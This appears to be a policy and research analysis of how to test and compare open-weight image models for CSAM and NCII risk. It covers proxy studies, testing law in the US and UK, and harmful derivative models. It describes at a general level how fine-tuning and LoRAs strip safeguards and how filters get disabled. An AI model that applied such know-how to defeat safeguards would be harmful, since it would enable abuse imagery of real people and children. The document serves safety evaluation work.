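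The multimodal models generally produced more unsafe images than the diffusion models. On a set of long, descriptive prompts, the main classifier flagged 28 percent of the images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and 20 percent of those from its faster Turbo version. The multimodal models' rates ranged from 30 percent for TokenFlow to 61.3 percent for Janus Pro. When the researchers translated these prompts into Chinese, both diffusion models' rates fell to zero, but only because their images were damaged or unrelated to the request.

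To test whether poor understanding explained the gap, the researchers took 50 prompts with complicated language from an anonymous message board and replaced the unsafe words to make harmless versions. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged images for 80 percent of the unsafe prompts and 75.5 percent of the harmless ones. The Turbo version's rates were 66 and 66.5 percent, and none of the multimodal models exceeded 5.5 percent on either set. A safeguard reacting to unsafe words probably didn't cause the damage, since the diffusion models failed about equally often on harmless prompts. The main classifier labelled 99.4 percent of the damaged images from unsafe prompts as safe.

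These damage rates can be used to estimate roughly how often the usable images were flagged. On the full set of message-board prompts, a second classifier flagged 7.6 percent of the Turbo version's images, the second-lowest rate of the seven models. If only 34 percent of its images were usable, the adjusted rate would be about 22 percent, higher than for four of the five multimodal models. The same adjustment raises the rate for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large from 1.2 to about 6 percent, which is still the lowest. Damaged images might explain all of the Turbo version's apparent advantage over most of the multimodal models, but only part of the parent model's. Both adjusted rates are probably too high, because the researchers chose the 50 prompts behind the damage rates partly for their complexity, and the models may have produced fewer damaged images on the rest.

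The study is good evidence that failure to understand a prompt can look like safety. It is weaker evidence that better understanding causes unsafe output, because the two kinds of model also differ in training data, design and possibly safety training. To test for causation, an experiment would have to improve one model's understanding and leave everything else unchanged. Friedrich and colleagues came closer by replacing only the text encoder, the part that converts a prompt into numbers. An encoder designed for safety reduced unsafe outputs from 16.6 to 9.6 percent, but it may also have understood the prompts less well than the original.

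The ranking also depends partly on the classifier. The second classifier agreed with human labels 73.5 percent of the time, compared with 89.2 percent for the main one. With the second classifier, both diffusion models had higher rates than Janus and TokenFlow on a set of short prompts. Its results do not consistently support the distillation explanation. The Turbo version, a distilled copy of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large that needs fewer steps, had a lower rate than the original on two prompt sets and a higher rate on three.

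### Rate multiplied by use

Even if a small model has a lower violation rate because of better safeguards, it can still cause more harm if people use it more:

*expected violating images = violation rate × number of attempts*

Suppose people make 10,000 attempts to get prohibited images from a large model with a 9 percent violation rate, and 100,000 attempts on a small model with a 3 percent rate. The large model produces 900 violating images and the small one 3,000. At these rates, the small model produces more violating images whenever it receives more than three times as many attempts as the large one.

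Use of the models could plausibly differ by this much. Black Forest Labs says the standard version of [dev] needs a graphics processor comparable to NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre chip, although compressed versions run on high-end home hardware. The 4B Base model fits on an ordinary gaming card, and Black Forest Labs has arranged for new ASUS ProArt laptops to support [klein] models. We can't tell from download counts how large the difference is, because one person may download a model and never use it while another makes thousands of pictures.

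A faster model also allows more attempts. A small model that makes one picture per second, with a 3 percent violation rate, would produce about 108 violating images in an hour of continuous use. A large model that takes 30 seconds per picture would produce about 11 in the same time, even with a 9 percent rate.

The harm the release adds also depends on what people would have used instead. If none of the 100,000 attempts on the small model would otherwise have happened, its release adds 3,000 violating images. If people would otherwise have made those attempts on an existing model with a 20 percent violation rate, they would have produced 20,000, so the release prevents 17,000 violating images. People who choose a model because it is fast or runs on their laptop might well switch to the safer one, but someone looking for prohibited images has little reason to give up a model that already produces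 them.

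## Testing for images that are illegal to make

Testers can compare the abilities of image models using only lawful pictures, but a positive result in a test for CSAM is an image that may be a crime to make or keep. Few organisations can lawfully run such a test, so hardly anyone else can repeat it to check the result.

### Why testers can't avoid making the images

A text model often refuses a request in words, so a tester may need to read only the first line of its answer. An image model running without filters usually draws something, and the tester can't tell whether the picture is prohibited until the model has made it.

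The precision of a ratio between two violation rates depends mostly on how many violating images the test produces, so improving the statistics makes the problem worse. In the earlier invented example, making ten times as many attempts narrowed the interval around the ratio but raised the number of violating images from 44 to 440. If those images are CSAM, the tester has made nearly 400 more of them to get a narrower interval.

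Testing for NCII is easier to do lawfully because testers can use photographs of adults who have agreed to take part, whereas no one can give this kind of consent for a child. A model has no information about whether the person in a photograph has consented, so a model that undresses a volunteer would presumably do the same to a stranger. Volunteers are less useful for testing text-only attacks, which rely on the model having learned what a named person looks like.

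### The United States

AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal in the United States, and as of September 2025 no federal law protected companies or researchers who might create it while testing a model (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). Some states, including Arkansas, exempt adversarial testing from their CSAM possession laws, but these exemptions are no defence to federal charges. The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children was the only group federally authorised to handle the material.

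Thorn, a nonprofit that builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, therefore depends on partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. When one of its models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for those partners to report back. David Rust-Smith, an engineer there, told Mithani that Thorn would do more red-teaming if the legal risks were clearer. Similar delays would seriously hamper a developer that wants to alternate testing and training over several rounds.

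Mithani also found that few companies discuss their CSAM tests publicly, possibly because they fear legal consequences. This may be one reason Black Forest Labs has not published absolute counts, since each CSAM violation counted is a potentially illegal image that somebody made.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, wants Congress to pass a narrow safe harbour law that would let technology companies red-team their models for CSAM without fear of prosecution. She argues that testers work under restrictions that offenders ignore, and that companies which sincerely want safer models take a legal risk by checking them.

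Pfefferkorn also considered remedies that don't need a new law. The Department of Justice could publish a letter promising not to prosecute such tests, much as it decided in 2022 not to prosecute good-faith security research under the main federal hacking law. The president could also issue an executive order. But a later administration could withdraw the letter or the order. Companies could negotiate private agreements with the department, but she doesn't think that would work on a large scale.

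The main worry about a safe harbour is that offenders could pose as safety workers to escape prosecution. Offenders can generate images on a home computer without a safe harbour, so it would mainly help them by giving them an excuse if the police caught them. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people employed by or under contract to a particular company. That would make the excuse much harder to use, since an offender would need a real employer or client to confirm it.

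The same limit would favour commissioned tests over independent ones. A firm in Cinder's position could test its client's model, but the law would have to specify whether the contract also covered tests of rival models. A university group with no contract would remain unprotected. Congress could make comparisons like the FLUX.2 one legally safer and still leave outsiders unable to check them.

Getting a bill through Congress may be harder than drafting it. Pfefferkorn has heard the objection there that making red-teaming safer would help large technology companies that deserve punishment. Her model for a bill is the REPORT Act of 2024, which made companies keep their reports of CSAM for longer. That short law passed the Senate by unanimous consent, which suggests that a narrow child-safety measure can succeed.

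### The UK testing defence

The United Kingdom has chosen to authorise testers in advance, which largely avoids the problem of offenders inventing an excuse afterwards. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, according to *Deepfakes to Deletion Orders* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Kingsley Napley. Section 111, which covers testing, came into force on 29 June.

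Section 111, as published by the UK government, allows the Secretary of State to make regulations giving authorised testers a defence to certain offences. Ministers do not appear to have made those regulations by early October 2026, and no tester can rely on the defence until they do.

An earlier version of the bill would have allowed tests only to investigate image generators intended for child abuse. The UK government widened it, arguing that without testing, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail or whether a fix has worked. The final Act covers tests of whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, so it includes general-purpose models such as FLUX.2. It also covers more than CSAM. In *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments*, Hanson (2025) introduced the change as a way to test AI models for extreme pornography and NCII too.

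The Act doesn't list who can become a tester. The BBC's *UK seeking to curb AI child sex abuse imagery with tougher testing* reported that the government had technology firms and child safety charities in mind, and MLex's *AI developers to face new UK testing rules* (2025) gave the Internet Watch Foundation as an example. Ministers could presumably also authorise a commercial testing firm or a university, but the Act doesn't entitle either to permission.

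Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, change them, and suspend or withdraw the authorisation. They can also charge fees to recover their costs and make breaching a condition a criminal offence, punishable with a fine. Lord Hanson, a Home Office minister, promised the House of Lords strict conditions and safeguards, in a speech reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025). The government also planned a group to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks of illegal material and support researchers' wellbeing, according to PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI-generated child abuse material* (2025).

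Parliament must approve the regulations in draft, so it will have a chance to examine these details. A Scottish Parliament committee agreed in January 2026 to ask both the Scottish and UK governments about the power.

The Act's list of offences may be its most useful feature for comparing models. The list includes showing and distributing indecent images of children as well as making and possessing them, so the regulations could protect a tester who shows an image to a second labeller or passes it to another authorised organisation. The list also includes possessing guidance on child sexual abuse, an offence that another part of the Act will extend to guidance on creating abuse images. A collection of prompts that reliably produce CSAM might count as such guidance, so testers may need protection to keep their prompts as well as their results.

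Authorised testers will also need the defence to examine some derivative models. The Act makes it an offence to possess an image generator made or adapted to create CSAM, though this offence was not yet in force in August 2026. Once it is, a tester without a defence could commit an offence by having such a model, even without running it.

The testing power permits tests but does not require any developer to submit to one. This matters less for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because an authorised tester can download the released weights without the developer's help. The tester would still need the developer's cooperation to examine checkpoints before release.

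### A child wearing glasses

Researchers without permission to test for CSAM can use a proxy concept, which is lawful content that they test for instead. In *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation*, Creţu, Kireev and colleagues (2025) used a child wearing glasses to study whether removing pictures of children from a model's training data prevents it from producing CSAM. The nonprofits Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommend removing such pictures from datasets that include adult sexual content, because a model might otherwise combine the two.

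In this proxy, glasses stand in for sexual content. The researchers chose glasses because, like nudity, they can change how recognisable people are and whether they look like children, but they raise no ethical concern.

They began by testing more than 20 automatic methods for finding pictures of children, using the picture, its caption or both. The best method caught 93.9 percent of the pictures of children in a sample of about 10,000, but it wrongly flagged 35 percent of the pictures without children. If 7 percent of a dataset of 2 billion pictures showed children, a filter that caught 94 percent of them would miss more than 8 million.

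The researchers then trained two pairs of models from scratch. The models in each pair differed only in whether their training data had been through the filter. One pair used CC3M, a general collection of captioned pictures, and the other used LAION-Face, a larger collection of pictures containing faces. The researchers tried 900 differently worded prompts for a child wearing glasses and ran an automated search for more effective ones.

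Paid raters used a seven-point scale to record how confident they were that each image showed a child wearing glasses. Each rating counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident. From these ratings, the researchers calculated how many attempts someone would need for a 95 percent chance of at least one success. This is the earlier formula for repeated tries, solved for the number of attempts:

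*n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)*

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *n* is rounded up to a whole number.

| | CC3M | LAION-Face |
|---|---|---|
| Training pictures before filtering | 2.3 million | 34.3 million |
| Estimated pictures of children left after filtering | 9,800 | 519,000 |
| Attempts needed on the filtered model, ordinary prompts | 12 | 9 |
| Attempts needed on the filtered model, automated search | 9 | 7 |
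| Average apparent age, unfiltered model | 7.6 years | 7.4 years |
| Average apparent age, filtered model, ordinary prompts | 15.0 years | 15.4 years |

Filtering made single attempts less successful. With ordinary prompts, and after adjusting for the style and quality of the images, raters' confidence was 2.4 points lower for the filtered CC3M model than for the unfiltered one, and 2.1 points lower for the LAION-Face model. But someone could make the 9 or 12 attempts needed in a few minutes. Needing 12 attempts implies a success rate of about 22 to 24 percent on each, and needing 9 implies about 28 to 31 percent.

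Creţu and colleagues attribute the difference between the two filtered models to dataset size, and expect filtering to work even less well for commercial models trained on billions of pictures. The expectation is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size. After filtering, children appeared in roughly 0.6 percent of the pictures in CC3M and 2 percent of those in LAION-Face, partly because the filter caught a smaller share of the children in LAION-Face. LAION-Face, the larger dataset, also consists entirely of pictures with faces.

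The filtered models could still draw children, but mostly teenagers. A yes-or-no label would miss this effect on apparent age. The shift towards teenagers also makes labelling harder, since people will probably disagree more often about whether a figure who looks 15 is under 18 than about one who looks seven.

Filtering also made the models worse at producing some lawful images. The filtered LAION-Face model had more trouble drawing playgrounds, and both filtered models drew mothers who looked older.

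Fine-tuning restored nearly all of the ability that filtering had removed, and it could also teach a model a concept that was absent from its training data. Creţu and colleagues conclude that current methods of filtering children out of training data give limited protection to closed-weight models, which developers keep on their own servers, and none to open-weight models. Their conclusion about open-weight models is right for someone willing to modify a downloaded model, but too strong for someone who only types prompts into it, who faces the same reduced success rate as the user of a hosted model, although nobody can limit their attempts.

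These figures don't apply directly to FLUX.2, because Black Forest Labs reports filtering out nudity and pornography, not children. Creţu and colleagues chose to filter children partly because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". They cite earlier findings that Stable Diffusion 2 models could still produce explicit content, even though their developer had removed the training images that an automatic classifier scored as most sexual. Filtering out sexual content therefore seems to be imperfect too.

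### From the proxy to the real harm

Thorn reasons that a model able to depict both children and nude adults can also produce sexual images of children. This warning is sensible because image models routinely combine things they learned separately.

The glasses study is weaker evidence for this reasoning than it first appears, because the filter missed thousands of pictures of children, some of whom were probably wearing glasses. The models trained on the filtered data may therefore have learned the combination from examples instead of combining the two concepts themselves. To test this properly, researchers would have to remove every picture of a child wearing glasses while keeping pictures of children without glasses and adults with them.

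Models can also fail to combine things that they can draw separately. In another part of the study, one model could reliably draw a cartoon character in a forest but not wearing glasses. A model that can draw two things separately can probably draw them together, but testers can't infer from this how often it will succeed.

A more basic limitation of this inference is that it does little to distinguish between models. Most general-purpose image models can draw children, and many can draw nude adults, so testing the two abilities separately would put many models in the same category. Their CSAM violation rates could still be very different, because post-training mitigation can suppress the combination while leaving both abilities intact.

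The glasses proxy has the same limitation. It helps evaluate filtering because the filter removes images of children, whatever they are wearing. But a safeguard trained to suppress sexual images of children should have no effect on pictures of children in glasses, so a model with an excellent safeguard and a model with none could get the same score.

Researchers could get around this by testing the mitigation method instead of the finished model. They could train a copy of a model to avoid drawing children wearing glasses while still drawing children and glasses separately, then attack it with the kinds of prompts used in CSAM tests. The result would show how well the method suppresses a combination, without anyone making an illegal image. But outsiders could do this only if the developer described its method in enough detail to copy.

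A proxy test could also overestimate or underestimate the real danger. Glasses are a small addition to a face, and Creţu and colleagues acknowledge that CSAM is more complex, so a model that can add glasses might still fail to produce CSAM. But the researchers used small models with an old design, and newer models can draw much more complicated scenes. All their test images also had to show faces, which CSAM does not always do. The researchers can't check how closely their proxy matches the real harm, because generating CSAM is illegal where they work.

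An authorised tester could check whether a proxy test ranks models in the same order as a CSAM test by running both on the same ten models. It could publish how closely the two rankings agreed without releasing any prompts or images. Close agreement would give everyone else a lawful substitute for the real test, at least for a while. The tester would have to repeat the check as models changed, because a developer could train its model to do well on the proxy.

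### Checking results without seeing the images

Outsiders can check much of a test without access to the illegal material. A detailed protocol would state the exact version of each model, its settings, the number of prompts and images, the kinds of attack and the labelling rules. Other researchers could apply it to lawful content, such as volunteers' photographs or a proxy concept. They could not confirm the CSAM rates, but they could find out whether, for example, the chosen settings put one model at a disadvantage.

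Full counts for each model would also let readers recalculate the rates and intervals, and publishing them doesn't require distributing any illegal image.

Labelling is harder to check. Creţu and colleagues found that raters did not always agree even on whether an image showed a child wearing glasses, and judging age and sexual content in a CSAM test is unlikely to be easier. Testers should have at least two people independently label a sample of the images and report how often they agreed for each model. They could also ask the same labellers to judge ages in lawful photographs of clothed adults and teenagers whose true ages are known. Outsiders could inspect those photographs and see whether the labellers tended to guess too high or too low.

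A tester can keep its prompts secret and still allow some verification. Before the test, it can publish a cryptographic hash of the prompt list. Changing any word in the list would change the hash. Adding a random string to the list before hashing it would prevent anyone from using the hash to confirm a guess at the contents. An authorised auditor who later received the list could check it against the hash to confirm that the tester had not dropped awkward prompts after seeing the results. The auditor could also compare the list with those from earlier rounds to see whether the tester had reused any prompts. Determining whether the developer had trained its model on the reused prompts would require evidence from the developer, such as its training records.

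The strongest check is to have a second authorised tester examine the result. That tester could relabel the first tester's images to find labelling errors, and run the same prompts again to find mistakes in the settings. They could also write new prompts under the same protocol to test whether the result depends on one team's ideas about how to attack a model.

Suppose the first tester makes 380 attempts on each model and gets 40 violating images from a rival's model and 4 from its client's. A second tester writes new prompts, makes the same number of attempts and gets 30 and 6. The ratio falls from 10 to 5, but the results are compatible because the first interval, from about 3.6 to 28, overlaps heavily with the second, from about 2.1 to 12. Combining the tests gives a ratio of 7, with an interval from about 3.6 to 13.5. The second test confirms that the client's model is safer but suggests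 that the first test somewhat overstated its lead.

A second test also creates more illegal images, so it makes sense to begin with relabelling, which creates none. Both organisations would need permission to hold the images, and the first would also need permission to share them. The UK regulations could allow this, but a British authorisation would not protect a partner in the United States. So for now, testers in different countries may be able to compare only their protocols and numbers.

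## What a test of unmodified weights leaves out

A test result, even one confirmed by a second authorised tester, describes the model only as its developer released it. Anyone who downloads the weights can fine-tune them or train a LoRA, a small add-on file that alters what the model draws. Black Forest Labs acknowledges that its evaluation "could not directly measure" how well the FLUX.2 safeguards withstand such changes.

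### Why safeguards might make modification harder

The company nevertheless expects its safeguards to be harder to get around than those of other models, saying they "should raise the expertise, data, and compute barrier" for someone who wants to add unsafe behaviour. The reasoning is clearest for data filtering. A model trained on many nude images can already produce them, so an abuser only has to undo whatever suppresses that ability. If filtering has removed most of those images from the training data, the abuser has to train the model further, which takes pictures, computing time and some skill. Post-training mitigation probably raises the barrier less, since it may leave the underlying ability in the weights.

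In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that safeguards in open-weight video models are worth having even if some people bypass them, because many perpetrators are minors with little technical skill. They compare this to online piracy, citing research in which removing pirated content from search results raised legal sales by 11 to 14 percent. The comparison is imperfect because someone who can't find a pirated film can buy it, while NCII has no lawful substitute. But some teenagers would plausibly give up if the first tool they tried didn't work.

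It is unclear how much of a barrier tamper-resistant safeguards present, and the research so far is not very encouraging. Casper and colleagues note that developers of these safeguards often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. When other teams attack them, the best last for only several hundred fine-tuning steps (updates of the weights). Safeguards that last longer tend to damage the model's general abilities. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

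Most of that evidence comes from language models. For image models, Kamachee and colleagues (two of whom also worked on the other paper) call most current methods of unlearning nudity brittle. They also cite a method by Abdalla and colleagues that withstood up to 2,500 training steps and left the model able to learn from harmless pictures. The designers reported that figure themselves, so an outside team might well get a lower one. In the study that used a child wearing glasses as a proxy, fine-tuning restored nearly all the ability that data filtering had removed.

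Black Forest Labs is probably right that FLUX.2 takes more work to misuse than a model with no safeguards, but the extra work could take only an afternoon.

### Measuring the cost of modification

A tester could settle this by measuring the violation rate several times, after spending progressively more effort on modifying the model. The result is a cost curve. If *v(c)* is the violation rate after an effort of *c*, the published comparisons report only *v(0)*. The barrier to reaching some rate *r* is then

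*barrier(r) = the smallest effort c for which v(c) ≥ r*

The following invented example compares two models that have equally good safeguards when unmodified, and a rival with weaker ones:

| Spent on modification | Model A | Model B | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 percent | 1 percent | 10 percent |
| $10 | 2 percent | 40 percent | 45 percent |
| $100 | 10 percent | 60 percent | 60 percent |
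| $1,000 | 55 percent | 65 percent | 65 percent |

A test of the unmodified weights can't distinguish Model A from Model B, and either developer could truthfully advertise a tenfold lead over the rival model. But spending $10 to modify Model B removes nearly all of its lead. Of the amounts tested, $100 is the smallest that brings Model A up to the rival's unmodified rate.

Money is only one measure of effort. Casper and colleagues list training steps, computing and the attacker's labour among the alternatives, and point out that there is no standard. Since Black Forest Labs' claim mentions expertise, data and computing, a test of it should record each of these separately: the attackers' experience and the time they took, the number of pictures they used, and the cost of the computing. Time should be reported alongside experience because a specialist might need only an hour to defeat a safeguard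 that would take a beginner a week.

The tester should also try several kinds of modification, because safeguards that resist one kind can fail against another, and plot the highest rate reached at each level of effort. Heavy modification can ruin a model, so the tester should run matched harmless prompts at every point on the curve to check whether the modified model still makes images good enough that people would use it.

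Developers rarely report adversarial fine-tuning tests. Casper and colleagues know of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported running such tests before release. Kamachee and colleagues found no mention of them in the technical reports for ten popular families of open-weight video models. Black Forest Labs openly acknowledges the gap.

For CSAM, the gap has a good legal reason, since the tester would have to build a model that produces illegal images. For NCII, the tester could lawfully measure much of the curve by using pictures of consenting adults to find out how much effort it takes to teach the model to generate nudity, and whether it will then produce a nude image of a volunteer. The tester could publish the curve without the method.

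### Who pays the cost

A cost curve shows how much it costs to make a harmful derivative, but most users don't have to make one. If one person spends $1,000 modifying a model and 10,000 people download the result, the cost is 10 cents per download, and only the person who modified the model needs any skill.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) measured this trade on a large scale in *Monet*. They use "Monet" to mean an open text-to-image model whose maker advertises it for a harmful service. To find such models, they turned the services that seven model-sharing sites prohibit or restrict into 99 search terms, then searched those sites and an archive that publishes no content policy. A language model sorted the results by purpose, using their descriptions. On a sample of 500 models that two people had also labelled, 88 percent of the harmful categories the language model assigned were correct, and it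 found 94 percent of those the people had assigned.

The search found 23,947 harmful models up to the end of May 2026, of which 22,806 were LoRAs. This total counts different versions and copies on different sites separately, and about 41 percent of the entries were declared copies from elsewhere, so the number of distinct models is much smaller. But the search missed models whose makers hide their purpose, such as some that the survey of more than 200 models found by testing. It also left out models that only edit uploaded pictures, which matter a great deal for NCII.

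"Harmful" here covers much more than Cinder tested for. More than a third of the entries involved copyright infringement, and about three quarters involved sexual content, much of which would be lawful in many countries. Wang and colleagues put 935 entries in the category for real people's likenesses and 1,105 in the one for minors in sexual contexts. Even if the two groups don't overlap, together they make up less than 9 percent of the total.

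The entries averaged about 8,800 downloads each. A few very popular models raised that average considerably, including one with more than 19 million downloads, roughly 9 percent of the total. On the site with the most entries, the average was about 1,550. Downloads are a poor measure of abuse, but these figures are high enough to show that many people usually get a derivative without having to make it themselves.

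People who can't make a derivative can also pay someone else to do it. Wang and colleagues traced one group of 668 entries to a commission business that displayed 914 completed orders. They also found that makers used openly available collections of explicit pictures and photographs taken from individuals' social media accounts. Training data for adult nudity therefore seems easy to get, whatever the computing costs.

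Black Forest Labs also relies on model-sharing sites to remove harmful derivatives. Removal probably deters casual users, but 997 entries remained available in the archive after the original site had banned them. Kamachee and colleagues describe a similar case from 2025, when one site banned models made to imitate real people and users organised to re-upload more than 5,000 of them to another site. Some stayed up there for nearly five months despite repeated requests to remove them.

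### Whether safer models have fewer harmful descendants

If the barrier works, base models with low violation rates ought to have fewer harmful descendants. About 92 percent of the entries that Wang and colleagues found disclose their base model:

| Base family | Harmful derivatives |
|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL and its adaptations | 14,246 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.x and 2.x | 4,812 |
| FLUX.1 | 1,844 |
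| Z-Image | 830 |
| Qwen-Image | 148 |
| FLUX.2 | 116 |
| HunyuanImage | 1 |
| Others | 138 |

FLUX.2 has few harmful descendants, but that doesn't by itself show that its safeguards work. HunyuanImage has only one, most likely because few hobbyists use it, yet Hunyuan Image 3.0 was the most vulnerable model in Cinder's tests.

These counts depend partly on popularity, because a model that many people use will attract more derivatives of every kind, including harmful ones. Older models have had longer to accumulate derivatives, and FLUX.2 had been out for only about six months when the count ended. Models that run on a home computer are easier to adapt. A licence that forbids commercial use, like the one for FLUX.2 [dev], may discourage people who want to sell their derivatives.

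Weak safeguards could even reduce the count, because nobody needs a derivative if the original model already produces the harmful images. Wang and colleagues tested 170 of the harmful models and 18 of their base models, and an automatic judge scored the images from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The derivatives averaged 3.42 on prompts that matched their advertised purpose. The base models averaged 3.07 across all the prompts, so many of them may have had little protection against harmful requests even before they were modified.

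An obvious way to correct for a model's popularity is to divide the number of harmful derivatives by the number of harmless ones. Kamachee and colleagues provide these counts for three generations of Stable Diffusion on one model-sharing site. The developer of Stable Diffusion 2 filtered adult content out of its training data, while the 1.x models were trained on data that contained a substantial amount of it. The report on Stable Diffusion XL doesn't give these details.

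| Generation | Derivatives tagged as sexual | Sexual derivatives per other derivative |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.x | 37,075 | 0.49 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.x | 186 | 0.20 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 19,015 | 0.69 |

Stable Diffusion 2, the filtered generation, had about 200 times fewer sexual derivatives than the generation before it by raw count, but only about a 2.5-fold difference by ratio. Most of the gap in the raw count is therefore because people made far fewer derivatives of Stable Diffusion 2 for any purpose.

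But the ratio probably understates what filtering achieved. Kamachee and colleagues quote users who said that people had abandoned Stable Diffusion 2 because it couldn't produce sexual content. If so, filtering caused some of the model's unpopularity, and dividing by popularity removes part of the effect that the calculation is meant to measure. Users also complained that the model was poor at celebrities and artists, so not all of its unpopularity came from the missing nudity. The true effect presumably lies between the two figures, which are very far apart.

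The same calculation isn't yet possible for FLUX.2. Black Forest Labs' download page for [dev] has listed 65 add-on files and 26 fine-tuned versions, but those counts cover only one of the five models on one site. The 116 harmful derivatives cover the whole family on eight sites, with copies counted separately. Comparing FLUX.2 with its rivals would require counting all the derivatives of each model on the same sites, over the same number of months after release.

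### A few video models

Kamachee and colleagues mainly ask whether video generation is repeating the history of image generation, in which a few open-weight models became the main tools for NCII. They selected ten families of open-weight video models, each with at least one model downloaded more than 10,000 times in the previous month. They then counted search results for each family in sexual and non-sexual forums, on a model-sharing site and in an archive of that site.

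Two of the ten families accounted for about 86 percent of the results in the sexual forums and 40 percent in the other forums. On the model-sharing site and its archive, a single family accounted for 62 percent of the sexual models and 41 percent of the rest. Comparing the two shares is a reasonable way to allow for popularity, and it shows that sexual use was more concentrated in a few families than other use was.

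The evidence is weaker on why these families dominate. The researchers name four families that people use disproportionately for sexual content, but only one accounts for a larger share of sexual results than of non-sexual results on every measure. The search results measure mentions and uploads rather than abuse, and the researchers had to use sexual content in general as a stand-in for NCII.

The developers' reported safeguards also don't correspond closely to the results. The developer of the family that led on the model-sharing site said, in a single sentence with no details, that it had filtered inappropriate content out of all its training data. Another developer reported no safeguards, yet its model had a very small share of the sexual results. Ten families with such sparse reporting are not enough to separate the effect of safeguards from that of quality or ease of use. The study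 does give good reason to concentrate on the few models that people adapt, since improving one of those could matter more than improving several that hardly anyone uses.

### What filters do to a comparison

Filters also change what a violation rate means in practice. Suppose Model A has a violation rate of 10 percent and Model B a rate of 1 percent, and that the same filter stops 95 percent of the violating images from either:

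| | Model A | Model B | Ratio | Extra violating images from A per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 10 percent | 1 percent | 10 | 90 |
| Filter on half of attempts | 5.25 percent | 0.525 percent | 10 | 47 |
| Filter on every attempt | 0.5 percent | 0.05 percent | 10 | 4.5 |

Model B is ten times safer in every row, but the absolute difference almost disappears when everyone uses the filter. Model A with the filter is also safer than Model B without it. A company choosing a model for a well-moderated service might therefore care more about the filter than about the weights. For someone running either model at home with no filter, the rates are still 10 percent for Model A and 1 percent for Model B.

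The general formula is

*rate in use = raw rate × (1 − share of attempts filtered × share of violating images the filter stops)*

When users filter half of their attempts, about 95 percent of the remaining violating images come from the unfiltered half. Improving the filter then has very little effect compared with getting more people to run it.

The ratio stays at 10 only if the filter works equally well on both models. Model B's few violations may be unusually subtle images that a filter tends to miss. If the filter stopped only 80 percent of them, Model B's rate would be 0.2 percent and the ratio would fall to 2.5. Testers should therefore run the filter on each model's images instead of multiplying every rate by the same number.

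People who make harmful derivatives have little reason to include a filter. Of the 1,141 complete models in Wang and colleagues' collection, 45 came with the standard safety filter, and eight of those included instructions for turning it off. Hosted services can also have weak controls. Kamachee and colleagues cite a count of 7,751 sexualised images in one hour in January 2026 from a commercial service whose developer had never released the model's weights.

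### Licences that require filters

A licence can make filtering a legal duty. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX Non-Commercial License v2.1* requires users either to maintain content filters or to have images reviewed for unlawful content before distributing or displaying them. Its restrictions also apply to derivatives, and anyone who passes on a derivative must include the licence. The licence prohibits generating CSAM and NCII, and circumventing the company's protections. Any breach automatically ends the licence, and the user must then stop using the model. Black Forest Labs' *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* also require paying businesses to either filter or review images.

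These terms bind businesses and also give Black Forest Labs grounds to ask a site to take down a harmful derivative without proving that anyone has used it to commit a crime. They are much less useful against private users. Someone who never shares an image could arguably choose the review option and never have to review anything. That person would still breach the licence by making NCII, but the company would be unlikely to find out. The two 4B models come with no such duty.

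A licence can increase the share of attempts that users filter, but nobody has published an estimate of that share for FLUX.2. If Black Forest Labs published the results of any random checks on deployers, readers could estimate the share among businesses. The share among people running the models at home would still be unknown, though it is probably much lower.

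## How the results are used in release decisions and in law

Black Forest Labs had Cinder test rival models to help it judge marginal risk, and reports that the results informed its decision to release the five FLUX.2 models. Since 2 December 2026, the European Union has banned image generators that lack adequate safeguards against producing NCII and CSAM, so developers can also use such results as legal evidence. But a result that supports a release decision may be poor legal evidence, because the marginal-risk argument compares a model with whatever else is available, while the ban depends on whether the model's safeguards work.

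### The marginal-risk argument

Black Forest Labs doesn't spell the argument out, but a full version would go like this:

1. People can already download other capable image models.
2. Those models produce prohibited images more readily than the new one.
3. Many people who misuse the new model would otherwise have misused one of the others.
4. Releasing the new model therefore adds little harm, and may even reduce it.

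The claim about availability is true in general, but not for every user or every attack. For a teenager, at least, a model that needs a data-centre processor is no substitute for one that runs on a gaming laptop. FLUX.2 can also combine up to ten reference pictures. If no earlier open-weight model could do this well, any violating output that depends on this ability, however rare, adds to what people could already make with open-weight models.

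The claim that rival models are more vulnerable has better support, since FLUX.2 did better than most of them in both Cinder's tests and those in *InGuard*. However, those tests covered only unmodified weights.

The claim about switching is the hardest to check, because nobody knows what people would have done without the release. It is possible, though, to work out how much switching the argument needs. Suppose people make *N* attempts to get prohibited images from the new model, which has a violation rate of *p*. A share *s* of those attempts replace attempts on a rival model with a rate of *q*. Then

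*change in violating images = N × (p − s × q)*

Releasing a model reduces the number of violating images if *s*, the share of attempts on it that replace attempts on a rival, is greater than *p*/*q*, the ratio of its violation rate to the rival's. If its rate is a tenth of the rival's, more than a tenth of the attempts must be replacements. With 100,000 attempts on the released model and rates of 1 and 10 percent, the release prevents a net 4,000 violating images if half of the attempts are replacements, but adds a net 500 if only 5 percent are.

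The best point in the argument's favour is that one in ten is a modest requirement, but determined abusers may not meet even that. Someone who tries the new model, gets nothing and goes back to the rival has added attempts without replacing any. A better or faster model may also attract people who never bothered with slow or clumsy tools, and their attempts don't replace any either.

Modification is a bigger problem. If modifying the new model raises its rate to the rival's, *p* equals *q*, and using the modified version can't reduce the total even if every attempt on it replaces one on the rival.

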